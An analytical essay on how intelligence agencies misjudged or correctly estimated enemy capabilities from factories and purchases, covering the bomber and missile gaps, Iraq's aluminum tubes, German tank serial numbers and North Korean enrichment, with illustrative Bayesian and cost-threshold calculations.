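Estimators in the 1950s decided that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet missile deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. This reasoning was sound while they had seen only a small part of the Soviet Union, but it became less so as their coverage improved. Eventually, ruling out another suspected launch site could not have changed the Air Force's view.

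The same reasoning went further in the Iraqi case. The WMD Commission found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq did *not* have banned weapons. When Iraqi officials said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story" and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the disagreement among US agencies. Jervis quotes a CIA memo on the supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories as saying that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

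After the surprise of 1991, analysts had good reason to suspect deception. But Jervis argues that they treated it as a fact rather than a hypothesis to test. They had not uncovered a series of recent deceptions, and they never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide. They also gave little weight to the testimony of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected in 1995. He told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks and that the programs were moribund, but the public heard that the programs were continuing.

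### Boasts and bluffs

Soviet deception made the estimates worse but does not account for their size. The Moscow air displays doubled the apparent number of bombers, but analysts could forecast hundreds only by assuming a production curve and an order for the aircraft. The agencies picked their figure of 500 missiles eleven months before Khrushchev claimed that production was successfully set up. His boasts helped keep the estimate high.

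Saddam Hussein's behavior was harder to interpret. Jervis cites postwar studies concluding that he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might have banned weapons, while he needed the UN to believe he had none so that it would lift sanctions. Some of the concealment had causes an outsider could hardly have guessed. Iraqi scientists, for example, would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. The Iraqis had, however, given the true explanation for the tubes.

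### Pressure from leaders, and the use of experts

White House pressure can't explain the Cold War overestimates. Most of the people pushing for higher estimates were Eisenhower's critics, and some members of Congress suspected him of ordering lower ones.

The argument about pressure mainly concerns Iraq. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, analysts were candid about how little they knew until mid-2002, when officials in Washington and London, who needed to win over a skeptical public, began to press for conclusions based on worst-case assumptions. In Washington they did this mainly by repeating the same questions until analysts could tell which answer was welcome. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and every analyst it interviewed denied having changed a judgment because of it. But it reports that the DOE analyst who helped coordinate the NIE,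 while denying any pressure, conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not reviving its nuclear program.

Jervis uses comparisons to test the claim that pressure caused the error. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. The American agencies resisted heavy pressure to say that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. And the CIA reached its conclusion about the tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was significant pressure. The timing is the strongest evidence, because it means that pressure did not create the central error. The agreement among foreign services is weaker evidence about the tubes, since British analysts were more cautious about them than most American agencies, and the Commission describes the Australian view as "inconsistent and changeable". Pressure more plausibly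 explains why doubts disappeared from the later estimates.

Sidelining experts also contributed to the error over Iraq, but not to the missile gap. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958–59, and the Director regularly called on a special panel. Their advice did not prevent the overestimate, probably because they were experts on rockets and the main uncertainty was what Soviet leaders had ordered. The dispute over the tubes was largely about engineering, and the government's own centrifuge specialists could have settled much of it, but in Levi's view the agencies effectively shut them out. He attributes much of the failure to technical incompetence, which could explain that part without any bias.

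### The British comparison

British and American analysts had very similar raw intelligence on Soviet missiles, and some of it may have been identical, yet British estimates of the ICBM program were more accurate. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) reports that Britain had access to the work of the American long-range radars in Turkey, which gathered much of this intelligence, and that missile experts from the two countries held special conferences. O'Daly also finds that British analysts did not inflate their estimates of Soviet long-range bombers. Since the evidence was so similar, the difference probably lay in what each country's analysts assumed about Soviet plans.

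The British method was not better in general, though. Its assumptions suited one Soviet program but not another, and for most of the period British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kinds that threatened Britain, were relatively poor. According to O'Daly, the British government cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, based on intelligence that later proved inaccurate.

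The experiment is imperfect because analysts who met regularly could influence each other's judgments. Still, both the experiment and the dissents of the US Army and Navy suggest that the evidence did not require a forecast of hundreds of Soviet ICBMs.

### Stoertz's defense of the estimators

Howard Stoertz's 1968 review, in the CIA's history of the missile gap, is the best statement of the estimators' side. He conceded that they had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but argued that they had faced strict Soviet secrecy and had little American experience with missiles to guide them. He said they had given figures reluctantly, because defense planners needed them, and had shared evidence among the agencies, invited dissents and re-examined the estimates when new information arrived. He also denied that they had caused the public alarm, because the agencies had not published the estimates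 and other people had compared them with American plans.

He listed the indirect evidence that had seemed relevant at the time. The Soviet Union had made good progress with shorter-range missiles and had led the way into space. It had also cut back its heavy bombers, presumably to concentrate on missiles. So when analysts lowered their bomber estimates, they took the lower numbers as a reason to expect more missiles. The missile buildup they expected did happen, but several years later than they had predicted.

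Much of this is fair, and it explains why the agencies offered numbers on such thin evidence, but not why the numbers were so high. A planner who needs a figure can use a wide range that starts low, and the Army and Navy were offering low figures from the same evidence. Stoertz himself traced the high numbers to the assumption that Soviet leaders would build up their force quickly and smoothly.

### Was the Iraq judgment reasonable?

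Jervis makes a bolder defense of the analysts who worked on Iraq. Saddam had sought nuclear weapons and used chemical ones. He had money, skilled technicians and a network of buyers, and no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. Jervis argues that it was therefore more plausible that Saddam had active weapons programs than that he had given them up. Better analysis, in his view, would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He also accuses the Senate committee of hindsight, because it tended to treat an inference as reasonable only if it had turned out to be correct.

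He still faults the analysts' reasoning. They failed to see that their conclusion rested more on Saddam's record than on the new reports. They read ambiguous reports as signs of a weapons program because they already expected one, and then counted those reports as further evidence for it. They also failed to notice when a fact, such as Iraq's use of front companies, fitted the innocent explanation equally well.

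The WMD Commission had already considered a similar defense in 2005 and accepted only part of it. It agreed that the suspicion was a reasonable starting point, but found that the agencies had come to presume it was true. It thought they should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know. The Commission made no such allowance for the judgment about the tubes.

The Commission has the better argument on the nuclear program. Saddam's record was just as bad in December 2000, when the agencies agreed that he did not appear to have restarted the program, so his record alone can't justify their later change of mind. Jervis replies that new reports had come in, but the main new evidence was the tubes, which a careful analyst should have taken for rocket parts. He concedes that with a different tube analyst, the CIA would probably have come close to INR's view that the evidence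 was insufficient. His defense is stronger for chemical and biological weapons, where Saddam's past use of gas and the missing stocks gave analysts more reason for suspicion.

### Why corrections came late

Some of the delay was deliberate. Stoertz reports that after the alarming estimate of December 1957, the estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments". They may have wanted to look steady, and the hostile Senate hearing of January 1960 showed how badly a change could be received. But gradual adjustment prolongs an error. Suppose a forecast stands at 800, new evidence supports 150, and each annual estimate closes half the remaining distance. The next three forecasts would be 475, about 310 and about 230, so the third would still be about 50 percent higher than the evidence justified.

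The estimating schedule made this worse. From 1954 to 1960 the agencies issued a comprehensive five-year estimate once a year, so a correction could wait for the next edition, as the correction to the bomber forecast did in 1957. When analysts count fewer existing weapons than expected, they can also keep the final number in a five-year forecast by assuming a faster buildup. Garthoff describes a similar problem between 1946 and 1952, when the agencies usually placed the worst Soviet threat a year and a half to two years in the future and postponed the date as time passed.

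Secrecy about the U-2 photographs kept the corrected bomber estimate from spreading, and secrecy about sources made the evidence on Iraq look stronger than it was. Jervis reports that analysts received only vague descriptions of their informants and so overestimated how many separate sources they had. Reports from a highly placed Iraqi, apparently the foreign minister, Naji Sabri, went to senior officials but not to working-level analysts. The officers in charge of the NIE took these reports as powerful confirmation. Yet according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Sabri had said that Iraq had no mobile biological laboratories and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build even a crude nuclear warhead with imported material.

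Publication also made the estimates harder to revise. The American and British governments had used them to argue for war, so a revision would have been a public admission of error. The agencies did not reconsider even after inspectors found the tubes being used for rockets. Jervis, who otherwise doubts that politics distorted the analysis, thinks this failure may be the best evidence that it did. He suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence with much care once they saw that war was coming. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

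## Cases where factories and purchases gave good warning, or too little

The bomber gap, the missile gap and the aluminum tubes are a poor sample for judging evidence from factories and purchases, because people study them for their failures and rarely investigate correct estimates. A rule drawn from these three cases alone, such as halving every estimate based on factories, would make estimates less accurate if analysts had often been right in other cases or had estimated too low.

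### German tanks

Allied estimates of German war production began much as the bomber estimates later did. According to Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, analysts usually either extrapolated from prewar figures using British or American experience, or worked out how much equipment the German army's known units ought to have. Reports from agents and prisoners were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for almost any estimate of a plant's output. By these methods, the Allies concluded that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks and was making 18,000 a year in 1942.

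In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began to study the serial numbers on captured equipment. German manufacturers marked nearly every part so that they could trace defects and supply the right spares. Suppose a factory numbers its products from 1 to N, and an analyst has seen k of them, the highest numbered M. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the standard estimate of the total:

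N ≈ M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

The highest number in a sample is probably not the last one made. The best guess is that the count of unseen numbers above it equals the average gap between the sampled numbers, which is M/k − 1. Adding that gap to M gives the formula.

The real tank numbers had gaps. A central authority gave each factory bands of numbers, and when a design changed, the end of a block of 100 went unused. The analysts noticed this because few captured tanks had numbers near the end of a block. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent of the sample fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the highest. They corrected for the unused numbers and checked the result against engine numbers. They concluded that Germany had built no more than 14,000 tanks, about 3,400 of them in 1942. Their monthly figures were close to those in German records, which the Allies obtained after the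 war.

| Month | Tanks per month, from serial numbers | Tanks per month, official Allied estimate of August 1942 | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | Over 1,500 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | Over 1,500 | 342 |

Shortly before the Normandy landings, the same group estimated production of the new Panther tank from two captured tanks. The rubber on each road wheel carried the number of the mold that had shaped it. One manufacturer had supplied about 20 of the wheels on one tank, and the highest mold number was 77. The formula gives 77 × (1 + 1/20) − 1, or about 80 molds. British manufacturers told the analysts how many wheels a mold could produce. As a check, the analysts compared the number of molds for three other German tanks with their known output. Both methods gave an estimate of about 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, and the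 true figure was 276.

This was an estimate of capacity, and it assumed that the wheel factories were running at full rate. The same assumption made the bomber forecast badly wrong, but it was much safer for a country that was losing a war and needed every tank it could build. The analysts also made a comparison with other German tanks, so they did not have to rely on British experience alone.

The group did much worse with the V-1 flying bomb. The numbering of finished bombs was too complicated to use, so the analysts applied the method that had worked for tanks to components such as fuel controls. They estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The factories had probably completed no more than 6,000, because they were short of sheet metal for final assembly. The analysts saw that their estimate did not fit the rate at which Germany was launching bombs, but they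 could not explain why.

Serial numbers could also lead to underestimates. The group underestimated the production of assault guns by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943, mainly because its field teams had neglected to record the guns' markings. One collector was known as "Panther-happy" for favoring Panther tanks. The method also requires access to the enemy's equipment, and the CIA had no captured Bison bombers to examine.

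### North Korea's centrifuges

North Korea's purchases are the closest comparison to Iraq's, but North Korea's suspected program was real. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress it had clear evidence that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant. The agency expected the plant to produce enough highly enriched uranium for at least two weapons a year, possibly by mid-decade.

Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, interviewed American and Asian officials and concluded that the main evidence for the plant was a set of orders for thousands of aluminum tubes from Germany and Russia. The tubes matched the outer casing of a known centrifuge type, the P-2. North Korea had also obtained about 20 centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology abroad, so Albright accepted that it had a small program. He doubted that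 a large plant existed, because the tubes were easy to buy and nobody had found large purchases of more sensitive parts. North Korea might have stored the tubes, bought them for someone else or given up on expanding.

The failure in Iraq made these doubts more persuasive. Albright pointed out that the agencies had produced both assessments at about the same time, and CBS News' *For Those Pesky Aluminum Tubes, It's Deja Vu All Over Again* made the same comparison. In 2007 US officials lowered their confidence in the enrichment claim.

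On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, to a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. He had expected to see a few small cascades of centrifuges (Hecker, 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*). From an observation deck, he saw two long halls that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. He could not confirm that they were running. If they worked as described, they could produce fuel for a small power reactor or, after some replumbing, up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Foreign governments had not detected the plant, even though they watched the site closely.

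The CIA was right that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium. Arms Control Wonk (2010) notes that this was never seriously in dispute and that people had argued only about the scale. The CIA's timetable is harder to judge. Hecker's hosts said construction had begun in April 2009, and when he visited the same building in February 2008, it still contained equipment for making reactor fuel rods. So North Korea was not building this plant in 2002. But in September 2009 North Korea announced that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. *North Korea from 30000 feet*, a later article by members of Hecker's party, argues that those experiments must have taken place somewhere else, because the building could not have been ready. An older plant may have existed, and the CIA may have been closer to the truth than its critics thought in 2007.

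Albright's argument from missing purchases had also worked against the claim about the Iraqi tubes. Its reliability depends on how well the analyst knows what a country has to buy abroad and whether anyone would notice those purchases. Hecker's hosts claimed to have made every component themselves, and Hecker admitted that outsiders knew little about what North Korean factories could make. He also cited evidence of purchases through Chinese companies.

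The tubes also had a possible innocent explanation. Foreign Ministry officials told Hecker on an earlier visit that they had shown American specialists the tubes at a missile factory, and that this proved there was no enrichment program. Some of the tubes may well have been for missiles, but seeing tubes used at one factory does not establish where the rest went or whether the country has centrifuges from another source.

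### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, Iraq was running a much larger nuclear program than Western governments realized, although they had noticed some of its purchases. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow seized electrical components bound for Iraq that were suitable for nuclear detonators. But US agencies had not detected a coordinated program.

They had largely missed Iraq's main route to enriched uranium, electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnet to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve, so they can be collected separately. The United States had used the method during the Second World War, then abandoned it because it consumed enormous amounts of electricity, and few analysts expected another country to revive it. Iraqi factories could also make many of the large, fairly simple parts, so Iraq placed fewer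 foreign orders that could have revealed the program. International inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War, with help from a defector.

Mirror-imaging usually led to overestimates in this history, but here it probably helped hide a real program. Analysts were looking for the purchases a modern enrichment program would need, but Iraq's scientists had chosen an old technology, partly because they could build it without much foreign help.

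### Soviet forces that outgrew the estimates

The agencies that overestimated Soviet heavy bombers in the 1950s also underestimated medium bombers, which had the range to strike Europe and Asia. From 1954 to early 1957 they expected the number of jet medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 the Soviet air force had more than twice that many, according to Garthoff. He attributes the error mainly to misjudging what Soviet planners needed. American analysts thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral to a contest between the two superpowers, but Soviet planners gave high priority to targeting the American and allied nuclear forces based close to their borders.

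The same mistake affected estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In 1960 the agencies thought Soviet planners needed 250 launchers, but the force reached 709. The estimates improved when analysts began to rely on launch sites. In March 1963 they counted about 600 finished launchers and 75 under construction, and correctly predicted a peak of 700 to 750. Construction was a good sign of production here because a half-built launch site has almost no other use and shows that a government has already placed the order.

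From 1963 the agencies' longer-term forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers were also far too low, though their figures for the current force and the next year or two were generally accurate.

| Year of estimate | Forecast of ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
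| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Satellites could photograph launch sites under construction, but not those the Soviet government had yet to begin. To forecast later years, the estimators again relied on assumptions about Soviet needs. They now thought that a few hundred missiles would be enough to deter an attack, and that Soviet leaders would not try to match the American force. Garthoff agrees with them about deterrence but finds it hard to understand why they did not expect Soviet leaders to seek parity. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet it had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Even the Air Force's dissent in 1964 went no higher than 900. The same kind of assumption that had made the forecast far too high during the missile gap now made it far too low, despite much better photographs.

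Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, made these underestimates famous. In two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he compared official American predictions with the forces the Soviet Union deployed. He used the comparison to challenge the common belief that American exaggeration of the Soviet threat was driving an arms race.

Wohlstetter's opponents mostly objected to what he had chosen to count. In Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who prepared many of the figures for Wohlstetter's articles, defends them as an attempt to base policy on facts. Paul S. Warnke, grandson of the arms control official Paul C. Warnke, who was Wohlstetter's main opponent in the 1970s, replies that Wohlstetter picked missile numbers and ignored qualities that US officials had regularly overestimated, such as accuracy and progress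 with multiple warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) supports part of this reply, finding that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do.

Les Aspin, a congressman who oversaw the intelligence agencies, reviewed a broader sample in *Debate Over U.S. Strategy A Mixed Record* (Aspin, 1980). He examined forecasts of eight Soviet weapons developments since 1949 and found overestimates, underestimates and at least two predictions that were close to correct. He blamed few of the errors on poor collection of intelligence. Garthoff's figures confirm that Wohlstetter was right about the number of missiles, but Aspin's review shows that missile numbers were not typical of the whole record.

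### What separated the good estimates from the false alarms

The clearest difference between the good and poor estimates is how close the evidence was to finished output. Allied analysts did well when they counted tanks, but they did badly with flying bombs, where they counted parts. In the 1950s, counts of Bisons leaving the factory were much more accurate than projections from a production curve, and in 1963 launch sites under construction gave a good forecast of medium-range missiles. But even an accurate count is useful only until the next batch of weapons can be built. The ICBM estimates of the 1960s were wrong about 1970 even though they were based on excellent counts.

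Independent evidence also helped. The tank analysts could compare chassis numbers with engine numbers, and later with gearbox numbers. In North Korea's case, the centrifuges from Khan were evidence of an enrichment program whether or not the tubes were connected to it. The evidence in the 2002 case against Iraq was less independent than it looked, because analysts already believed Iraq had a nuclear program and interpreted dual-use purchases, such as magnets, accordingly.

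An item is stronger evidence of a nuclear program if it has few other uses. A complete centrifuge is hard to explain innocently, whereas an aluminum tube may be for a rocket. Finding such distinctive items does more to confirm a program than not finding them does to rule one out. Iraq before 1991 and North Korea after 2002 both got further than analysts expected, partly because they could do without some of the distinctive purchases analysts were looking for.

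These cases can't show how often factories and purchases are reliable signs of capability, because nobody has a list of every time an agency saw a suspicious one, including those it correctly dismissed. Many correct estimates are probably still classified or unstudied by historians. The conclusion can also depend on which cases are chosen, as the dispute over Wohlstetter's missile numbers showed.

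It is also easy to find a pattern in a small set of cases once the outcomes are known. Suppose there are seven cases, three good estimates and four bad ones, and an irrelevant feature is present in three of the seven at random. The chance that it appears in exactly the three good ones is 1 in 35. Someone who looked at ten such features would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one that perfectly separated the good estimates from the bad.

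The cases are also not independent. The surprise of 1991 made analysts more willing to believe in an Iraqi program in 2002, and the error in 2002 made people more doubtful about North Korea in 2007. Garthoff reports that the low ICBM estimates of the 1960s increased alarm about Soviet missiles in the 1970s. Because some of these errors were partly reactions to earlier ones, they are weaker evidence about judging capability from factories and purchases than the same number of unrelated errors would be.

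The finding about finished output is better supported than the other two because it does not depend only on comparing different countries and decades. The same group made the tank and V-1 estimates, using much the same method against the same enemy. The difference also makes sense because a shortage of sheet metal can make the number of V-1s differ from the number of fuel controls, but it cannot change how many finished tanks a factory has already made. The evidence for independent signs and distinctive items is weaker and depends heavily on how one interprets the two Iraq cases and the unfinished North Korean case.

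## How much one sign should change an estimate

Analysts who can't see finished weapons can use a rule from probability theory to decide how far a new factory or a suspicious purchase should change their estimate. The probabilities and costs in the worked examples below are illustrative, and no agency used them.

### Bayes' rule and the aluminum tubes

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a suspicion is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

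new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express how likely the suspected capability was before the new sign appeared, or the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how probable the sign is if the suspicion is true, divided by how probable it is if the suspicion is false. Zlotnick took part as an analyst in CIA research on the rule, which he describes in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. In his example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

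Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1/4, that Iraq has a centrifuge program, and then hears that Iraq has ordered the tubes. If the chance of such an order is 0.3 if Iraq has a program and 0.6 if it only makes rockets, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.6, or 1/2. The new odds are 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, a probability of about 11 percent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 imaginary countries in Iraq's position, 20 have a program, and 6 of those order the tubes. The other 80 have only rockets, and 48 of those order the tubes. So 54 countries order the tubes, and 6 of them, or about 11 percent, have a program.

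So an alarming purchase can be evidence against the suspected program. CIA analysts put most of their effort into showing that the tubes could work as rotors, which affects only the 0.3, but the answer depends just as much on the 0.6.

The fall to 11 percent rests on the debatable assumption that a government with a secret centrifuge program would have avoided such an order, perhaps because openly faxed specifications for a controlled metal would attract attention. The former head of Iraq's centrifuge program did say he would have arranged better security. But Iraq's army needed rockets either way, and if the rocket factory would have ordered the same tubes with or without a centrifuge program, the ratio is about 1 and the probability stays near 20 percent. The safer conclusion is that the tubes gave little reason to raise the estimate, not that they should have halved it.

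The next table shows how the illustrative result changes with the starting probability and the likelihood ratio.

| Starting probability | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The Army's rocket analysts said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. If that meant a chance of 0.03 instead of 0.6, the ratio would be 10, and the same order would raise the probability from 20 to 71 percent. A mistake about rockets could therefore cause a false alarm about centrifuges, even if every judgment about centrifuges was correct.

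An event that is unlikely to begin with can remain unlikely even after a good sign of it appears. In a medical example from Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, 20 percent of patients are sick and a positive test is three times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. A patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick. In strategic warning the starting odds are usually much lower because, as Zlotnick notes, next week normally turns out much like this week. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent and a sign is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times, the sign raises the probability to only about 9 percent, so most alarms based on it would be false.

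Analysts rarely agree on a starting probability, and no table of past cases could have supplied one for Iraq. They can still agree on how much a sign should change each of their estimates. In the CIA research, participants judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the odds. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on exact numbers. Supporters replied that analysts who use words disagree just as much, but that their disagreement is harder to see.

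### Combining several signs

If two signs are independent under each hypothesis, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose the chance of finding no large orders for bearings and end caps is 0.4 if Iraq has a centrifuge program and 0.95 if it doesn't. Finding no such orders then reduces the odds of a program from 1/8 to 1/19, which is a probability of 5 percent.

Many signs should barely change an estimate. The CIA's spin tests of Iraq's aluminum tubes had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a tube spins equally well whether it was bought for a rocket or a centrifuge. Zlotnick describes a similar problem near the climax of a crisis. By the time the larger country moves troops to the border, threats and propaganda may have convinced the analyst that it will at least put extreme pressure on its neighbor. The troop movement is about as likely if the country only wants to apply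 pressure as if it plans to invade, so the ratio is again near 1, even though the movement looks like a clear warning in hindsight.

Reports of doubtful accuracy are even harder to weigh, because analysts tend to judge a report by whether they already believe what it implies, and so count their starting odds twice. In 1962 some analysts doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles near Havana, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would not be foolish enough to send any. Analysts made the opposite error on Iraq when they took ambiguous reports as confirmation of a program they already expected.

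### Why errors along a chain grow

Analysts also have to estimate how large a capability is, and their errors multiply from step to step, as with the truck factory. Suppose a bomber forecast depends on the number of plants building the aircraft, the peak rate at each plant, the share of that rate the plants achieve and the share of the output that reaches combat units. The true total is 100. An analyst who sets each quantity half too high gets

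100 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 506

This is five times the truth.

Unrelated errors would partly cancel. Suppose each of the four figures is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. In six of the 16 equally likely combinations, two high figures offset two low ones and the total is exactly right. Only one combination, with all four figures too high, produces the fivefold overestimate.

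The errors do not cancel when they come from the same assumption. An analyst who believes Soviet leaders have ordered as many bombers as possible will assume more plants, a higher peak rate, fewer interruptions and a larger share for combat units. If the belief is wrong, all four assumptions inflate the estimate. The chance of a fivefold overestimate is then the chance that the belief is wrong, which might be one in two, instead of the one in sixteen it would be if the four errors were independent. Averaging the forecasts of several agencies won't help if they all hold the same belief.

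The agencies' forecast of Soviet bombers was about five times too high, and so was their 1956 forecast of 350 to 400 Soviet tankers by 1960–61. Garthoff calls the tanker error a corollary of the bomber error. In both forecasts, the agencies assumed that Soviet planners gave intercontinental attack the same priority as American planners did. A reader who treated the tanker forecast as support for the bomber forecast would have counted the same assumption twice.

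### When weak evidence justifies action

Officials often have to act before they know whether a threat is real. Let p be the probability that it is, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed warning. If they respond, the average cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If they don't, it is p × M. Responding is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should respond whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1/20, or 5 percent. At 11 percent, they should respond even though the threat is probably not real. Cold War estimators were partly right, because weak evidence can justify precautions when a missed warning could bring disaster.

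A high M lowers the threshold for acting but does not change p, the probability that the threat is real. The damage that Soviet missiles could do was not evidence that the Soviet Union was building them. An analyst who raises an estimate from 11 to 60 percent out of caution counts the harm from a missed warning twice, because officials also allow for it when they decide what to do.

This matters most when several decisions depend on one estimate. Suppose that sending inspectors to Iraq unnecessarily would do 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a real program would do 49. Inspections are then justified if the probability of a program is above 2 percent. If an unnecessary war would do as much harm as missing a real program, the threshold for war is 50 percent. At 11 percent, officials should send inspectors but not invade. At 60 percent, the same rule would favor war over doing nothing. This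 simplified rule assumes that the response works and ignores what officials might learn by waiting. Inspections also produce new evidence, which is another reason to try them first.

Governments can prepare for a threat without calling it likely. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon paper on nuclear forces for the late 1960s, considers a Soviet combination of accurate multiple-warhead missiles and missile defenses that would be more dangerous than anything in the National Intelligence Estimates. It describes this combination as not likely, but within Soviet technical reach over the next ten years. The distinction had been less clear during the missile gap. Until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could have. It then began reporting how many the Soviet Union would probably have.

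Setting the right threshold also requires an accurate value for F. If officials rate the harm from a false alarm at 1 and the harm from a missed warning at 99, they will respond to any probability above 1 percent. If the harm from a false alarm is really 10, the threshold should be about 9 percent. Estimators in the 1950s believed that an overestimate would only lead the country to buy too much insurance, a belief that can be tested against the history of the three false alarms.

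### What the bomber gap cost

American leaders sped up B-52 production more than once during the bomber scare. In 1955 TIME reported that the Air Force secretary, Harold Talbott, had sped up the schedule by 35 percent after weeks of conflicting reports about American and Soviet air power. The Air Force would have 500 of the bombers in 1958 instead of 1959. The administration later raised the planned peak from 17 bombers a month to 20. The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the administration expected to reach that rate in early 1958.

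Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes three months of Senate hearings in 1956 that wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had more bombers of the B-52's class than the United States. *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a newspaper report from that June, reported that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called an attempt to add $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget "phony". Congress still added about $900 million. In July The Press quoted *The Times* of London, which warned that spending more on bombers and less on foreign aid was contradictory, because American bombers depended on overseas bases that the aid helped secure.

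In 1957 Wilson cut the B-52 production goal to 15 a month and said US intelligence had overrated Soviet production. TIME reported he had other reasons too. A better version of the B-52 was in testing, and a slower schedule would leave the Air Force with fewer old models. A new bomber, the B-58, was also doing well. He cut the goal for jet tankers by the same amount, although the Air Force was short of them.

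The direct waste was probably limited. Boeing was making only about six B-52s a month when Wilson first asked for 20, so much of the increase he cancelled had only been planned. The Air Force had also approved a force of 408 B-52s in March 1954, before the Moscow air displays of 1955, and its bomber commander, General Curtis LeMay, already wanted more. The scare sped up a purchase already under way and probably enlarged it, but the aircraft were useful and served for decades.

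### Did the missile gap set the size of the American force?

The missile gap may have had larger effects, though historians find them harder to isolate. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* acknowledges that both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to make policy in response to a Soviet advantage that did not exist. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during those years. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land, 656 Polaris launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to the *Mutual Deterrence* speech by Secretary of Defense McNamara (1967).

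He also said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear force", as quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he explained that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but had the industrial capacity to build many more, and that Washington could not be sure of its intentions. He blamed the build-up on a lack of accurate information, but did not call it unjustified.

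In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he described the planning differently. Officials considered how they might use nuclear weapons, worked out the force this required, and compared it with the force they had or planned. On this account, the number came from American requirements, not from a race to match Soviet launchers.

The two accounts are compatible, because those requirements depended partly on the Soviet force. McNamara said in his speech that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Planners wanted enough weapons to survive a surprise attack, so the more Soviet missiles they feared, the more weapons they needed. McNamara said they had to assume "a worst plausible case".

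His claim that better information would have meant a smaller force is still doubtful. Washington built 1,000 Minutemen to guard against a future Soviet build-up, not to close a missile gap, which the agencies had stopped believing in by September 1961. An accurate forecast for 1964, when the Soviet Union had only 209 ICBM launchers, would have supported a smaller American force. But by 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,371, far more than the agencies had predicted, and an accurate forecast of that number might have supported a larger one.

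That argument fails if the Soviet build-up was itself a response to the American one. McNamara thought such reactions drove the arms race. If he was right, the false alarm helped create the threat that later seemed to justify the American force. The launcher counts can't settle whether he was right, because they don't show why Soviet leaders built what they did. The missile gap probably enlarged the American force, but by an unknown amount.

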